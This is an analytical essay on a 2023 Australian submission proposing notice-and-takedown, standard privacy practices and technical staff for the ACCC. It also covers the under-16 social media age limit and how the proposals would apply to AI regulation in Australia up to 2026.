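The submission proposes a notice and takedown rule for scams, harmful apps and fake reviews, under which a platform becomes liable for a harmful post if it fails to act after someone reports it. The rule is a compromise between full liability, which would lead platforms to delete too much, and no liability, which would give them little reason to look for scams. Its model is the American copyright law of 1998, which protects websites from lawsuits if they remove infringing material on request. Even sites notorious for pirated material now claim to follow that procedure.

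A platform benefits from the protection only if it would otherwise face a real risk of losing in court. In early 2023, Australian law was unclear about when platforms were liable. The ACCC had lost a case against Google and was still pursuing Meta over misleading advertisements. Cohney and colleagues therefore wanted parliament to clarify the law.

They also acknowledge that complaints are easier to send than to contest, which is a serious problem. A company could flood a platform with automated complaints about a competitor, and the competitor would have to contest each one by hand. Their remedy is a counter-notice. The platform removes the reported item and tells the person who posted it, and if that person objects, the platform promptly restores it. If the complainant persists, the platform can keep or remove the item without losing its legal protection, and an ombudsman can settle the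 dispute.

This helps a business whose listing has vanished, but it is less useful for honest reviewers. A restaurant could report a genuine one-star review and have it removed before anyone judged the complaint, and the reviewer might not bother to object. The article in Pursuit describes a less strict rule, under which platforms must promptly check reports and act accordingly. Checking first protects the reviewer but leaves real scams online for longer.

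Relying on reports alone would miss most scams, because the losses are spread over many victims, few of whom have much reason to complain. The submission therefore also proposes baseline duties that apply before anyone reports anything. The UTS Centre for Media Transition, a research centre in Sydney, supports a similar approach, combining a general duty of care over platforms' systems with notice and takedown for illegal material.

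### Replacing the "I agree" button

Notice and consent permits a use of data once the user has been shown the terms and agreed to them. Cohney and his co-authors argue that this protects almost nobody, because most people don't read the terms, few could understand them, and a customer who did both still couldn't negotiate. They propose a standard set of privacy and security practices, which platforms and regulators would develop together and every platform would follow.

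The submission goes further by supporting a proposal to make all written low-value contracts unenforceable. The idea comes from the contract scholar David Hoffman, who worked with Cohney on the token-sale study. The submission argues that bans on unfair terms have disappointed because such terms remained common in Australia and New Zealand after both countries acted against them.

But the submission also cites evidence that people obey contract terms whether or not a court would enforce them. This counts against Hoffman's idea too, because a company could keep printing the same terms and many customers would go on believing them. Standard practices avoid that problem, but the largest platforms would help write the rules and could favour ones that smaller rivals would struggle to afford to follow.

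### Purpose limitation and the flashlight app

The article's third proposal, which isn't in the submission, is to give users enforceable rights over their data, like those in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its main example is purpose limitation, which it describes as a rule that mostly limits companies to using data for a "reasonable purpose". A flashlight app couldn't use your ID to track your location, even if the terms and conditions said it could.

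Article 5 of the GDPR instead requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to then process it in a way that is incompatible with them. The test compares the new use with the stated purpose and does not include the word "reasonable".

If the flashlight app collected an ID to set up an account and later used it for tracking, purpose limitation would apply directly. If the developer disclosed from the start that the app tracked people to sell advertising, the purpose wouldn't have changed. Other European rules would have to stop the tracking, such as those against collecting more data than the purpose requires and those requiring clear requests for consent. The article's conclusion is sound, but purpose limitation alone doesn't establish it.

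The article's wording is closer to Australia's Privacy Act, which lets an organisation reuse personal information for a related purpose that the person would reasonably expect. The Act also allows reuse with the person's consent, a weakness that Cohney and his co-authors want to remove. The GDPR also allows organisations to rely on consent, and Europeans still click through many cookie banners.

Someone also has to enforce people's rights. The submission says that litigation costs too much for consumers and small businesses, which leaves the ACCC to police unfair contracts almost alone. A person whose flashlight app has tracked them would also struggle to afford a lawsuit, and might never find out about the tracking.

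### Technical researchers for regulators

The ACCC can already demand documents from companies. The submission argues this isn't enough, because large platforms are careful about what they put in writing. It cites an internal Google guide warning staff that courts and regulators pay attention to their words. A regulator with its own computer scientists could instead study what the product does. It could collect online reviews to see how well a platform's fraud protection works, or test whether people would use a different search engine if Google weren't the default in Chrome.

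The submission's model is a small technology office at the US Federal Trade Commission, where Cohney once worked. It also recommends two measures to help outside researchers. One is a law to stop platforms from punishing people who study them in good faith, as Facebook did in 2021 when it blocked the personal accounts of New York University researchers who were investigating misleading advertisements. The other would require large platforms to publish statistics twice a year on topics such as content moderation.

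This proposal follows most directly from Cohney's research, which repeatedly found that software didn't do what its makers had promised. It is also a request for public money for the kind of work he does, and neither document estimates the cost. Technology companies can outbid a regulator for good staff. Even a good study changes little if the law doesn't forbid what it finds, so this proposal depends on the other proposals.

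### The social media age limit

Since December 2025, social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Cohney criticised the plan on 10 September 2024, before the government had settled on an age or introduced a bill. In comments collected in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2024), he agreed that the internet wasn't safe for young children but called the proposal "light on details and high on risks". He said that if platforms had to store people's IDs, hackers would have another tempting target and adults would lose privacy. He wanted the law to make device manufacturers build in more safety features for parents to use.

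Cohney also wrote an article for Pursuit, *Banning kids from social media? There's a better way*. According to the University of Melbourne, it argues that the plan overestimates the technology available to limit access and overlooks the benefits of social media. He also made a submission to the Senate inquiry into the bill. The bill went to the committee on 21 November 2024, submissions closed the next day, and the committee reported on 26 November.

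The government argued that platforms profit by keeping children's attention, and that features such as constant notifications harm children's sleep and concentration. It compared the limit to age restrictions on alcohol and cigarettes. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024 [Provisions]* (2024) supported the bill. The committee's chair wrote that there was no robust evidence that social media was safe for children under 16. The report also describes a British study of more than 17,400 people in which social media use predicted a later fall in life satisfaction among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15.

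Not all the evidence supports a minimum age of 16. Susan Sawyer, a researcher in Melbourne, testified that the greatest harms appeared to be among girls aged 10 to 13 who used social media for more than two hours a day, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. Most of those girls were already below the major platforms' own minimum age of 13. That supports enforcing the old limit at least as much as raising it. The British result for boys is better evidence for a limit of 16, though it doesn't prove that social media caused their unhappiness.

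Parliament addressed much of Cohney's worry about IDs. The committee recommended that platforms should not be able to compel anyone to use government ID, and UNSW's *Age gating ushers in a new era for social media* (2025) explains that platforms may ask for it but can't make it a condition of access. Platforms don't have to check every user, but they must find and remove under-age accounts and can't rely only on users' stated ages.

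Other methods of age assurance, which means checking or estimating whether a user is above a given age, also have privacy problems. The Strategist's *Technical challenges in Australia’s under-16s social-media ban* criticises platforms for profiling children's behaviour, using error-prone facial recognition and relying on foreign contractors who may leak data. It favours a digital wallet that uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that can show that someone is over 16 without revealing their name or birthday. This would address Cohney's fear of stored IDs, but it wouldn't stop a teenager from borrowing an older brother's phone.

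Accounts differ on how well the limit works. In the University of Sydney's *Australia banned under-16s from social media*, a teenager named Cruz says that almost everyone his age is still on the apps because it is so easy to get back on. Lara Leung, a 15-year-old from Melbourne, lost about half her apps, never tried to return and had been "kind of excited" about the ban. Two accounts are too few to show which experience is more common. Some lawmakers evidently thought the first rules were too weak, because a bill to strengthen enforcement went to a Senate committee on 1 July 2026, according to Democracy Counts' *Online Safety Amendment (Strengthening Enforcement for the Social Media Minimum Age) Bill* (2026).

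Cruz's mother already does roughly what Cohney recommended. She runs her son's phone through her own Apple account, approves any changes and reads his messages a few times a week. Better tools would make this easier for others, but parents would still need the time and confidence to use them. The government designed the age limit partly to take that burden off parents. Cohney's alternative would also give more responsibility to Apple and Google, which is awkward given his worries about Big Tech's power.

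### Applying the proposals to AI

Cohney came closest to a position on AI law in a 2023 submission with ten Melbourne colleagues. Ahmad, Cohney and colleagues (2023) warned in *Submission in Response to the 2023-2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy Discussion Paper* that AI was accelerating the collection of data about workers and customers. A company might monitor its employees' computers for signs of an intruder, then use the same records to count their rest breaks or sell conclusions about their work habits. The group asked for privacy and human rights protections in law, and for unions and privacy experts to help design them. The contributors are listed alphabetically, so there is no way to tell who wrote this part.

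That example is about purpose limitation, though the submission doesn't use the term. The rule would extend naturally to chatbots, but this and the other applications below are inferences, not Cohney's proposals. A company that collected a conversation to answer a question would have to show that training its next model on the conversation was compatible with that purpose. The company might avoid the rule by stating a purpose as broad as "improving our services", so a regulator would have to insist on narrower ones. The regulator would also have to act early, because deleting a chat log doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

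AI complicates the case against notice and consent. A language model can read a long contract in seconds and point out the worst terms, so customers no longer need legal training to understand what they are accepting, but they still can't negotiate. If an AI agent clicks "I agree" while shopping for someone, that person may know even less about the terms than before. Standard practices would help, for example by barring companies from training chatbots on conversations unless the user opts in.

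Notice and takedown is poorly suited to chatbots because it is meant for content that a user posts publicly and a platform merely hosts. A chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, and the company's own model wrote it. By the time anyone complains, the user may have acted on bad advice, and the model can give the same advice to someone else in different words. Requiring a company to act only after a complaint would also be too lenient when its own product caused the harm.

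The rule would still work for AI-generated material that people post on platforms, such as fake reviews and scam advertisements. AI makes this material easier to produce, but it also makes false complaints easier to write. Small businesses could also use AI to write their counter-notices, which would reduce the imbalance that worried Cohney and his co-authors.

Technical researchers would be at least as useful for regulating AI as for regulating social media. A regulator could send a chatbot the same request thousands of times and measure how often it gives dangerous advice. This would be better evidence than any document from the company. Legal protection would let outside researchers publish their own tests without losing their accounts.

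Cohney and his co-authors designed the four proposals to protect consumers from platforms. None of them would directly stop a model from breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a weapon. Those dangers call for other measures, such as testing models before release.

### Where Australian AI policy stands

Australia has no general AI law. Under its National AI Plan, from December 2025, the government relies on existing laws and asks each regulator to deal with AI in its own field. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a new AI Safety Institute. The institute is meant to test AI systems, share what it learns and advise regulators on whether companies are obeying the law. This resembles Cohney's call for technical researchers, but he wanted them inside the ACCC, which can take a company to court, whereas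 the institute only advises.

The plan cites a Treasury review that found consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for any others. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) reply that it is hard to work out who is responsible when a complex system acts partly by itself, and that Australian courts have heard almost no test cases. Both claims can be true, since a consumer may have a legal right without knowing whom to sue. The institute was still recruiting staff when they wrote in March 2026.

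On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department and new national standards, with legislation to follow in early 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls this a significant shift away from voluntary guidance. Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, sees a continued preference for softer standards over strict rules such as mandatory guardrails. Her reading fits the details better so far, because the firmest commitments cover the power and water that data centres use, with little on how AI models should behave.

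Five days later the government listed its priorities for consumer safety, which are closer to Cohney's concerns. It plans a digital duty of care that would require AI companies to design for safety and address harms before they occur, much like the baseline duties in his 2023 submission. It also plans further privacy reform, which could limit the reuse of chat logs, and measures to make the use of AI at work safer. The other two priorities are a review of consumer protections for AI-driven pricing and shopping agents, and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The list does not include more technical staff for the ACCC.

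Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI on 20 August 2026 to examine, among other things, whether existing laws are adequate. Its report was due on 30 November, a few months before the government plans to introduce its standards, so the committee's findings could still affect what those standards require.
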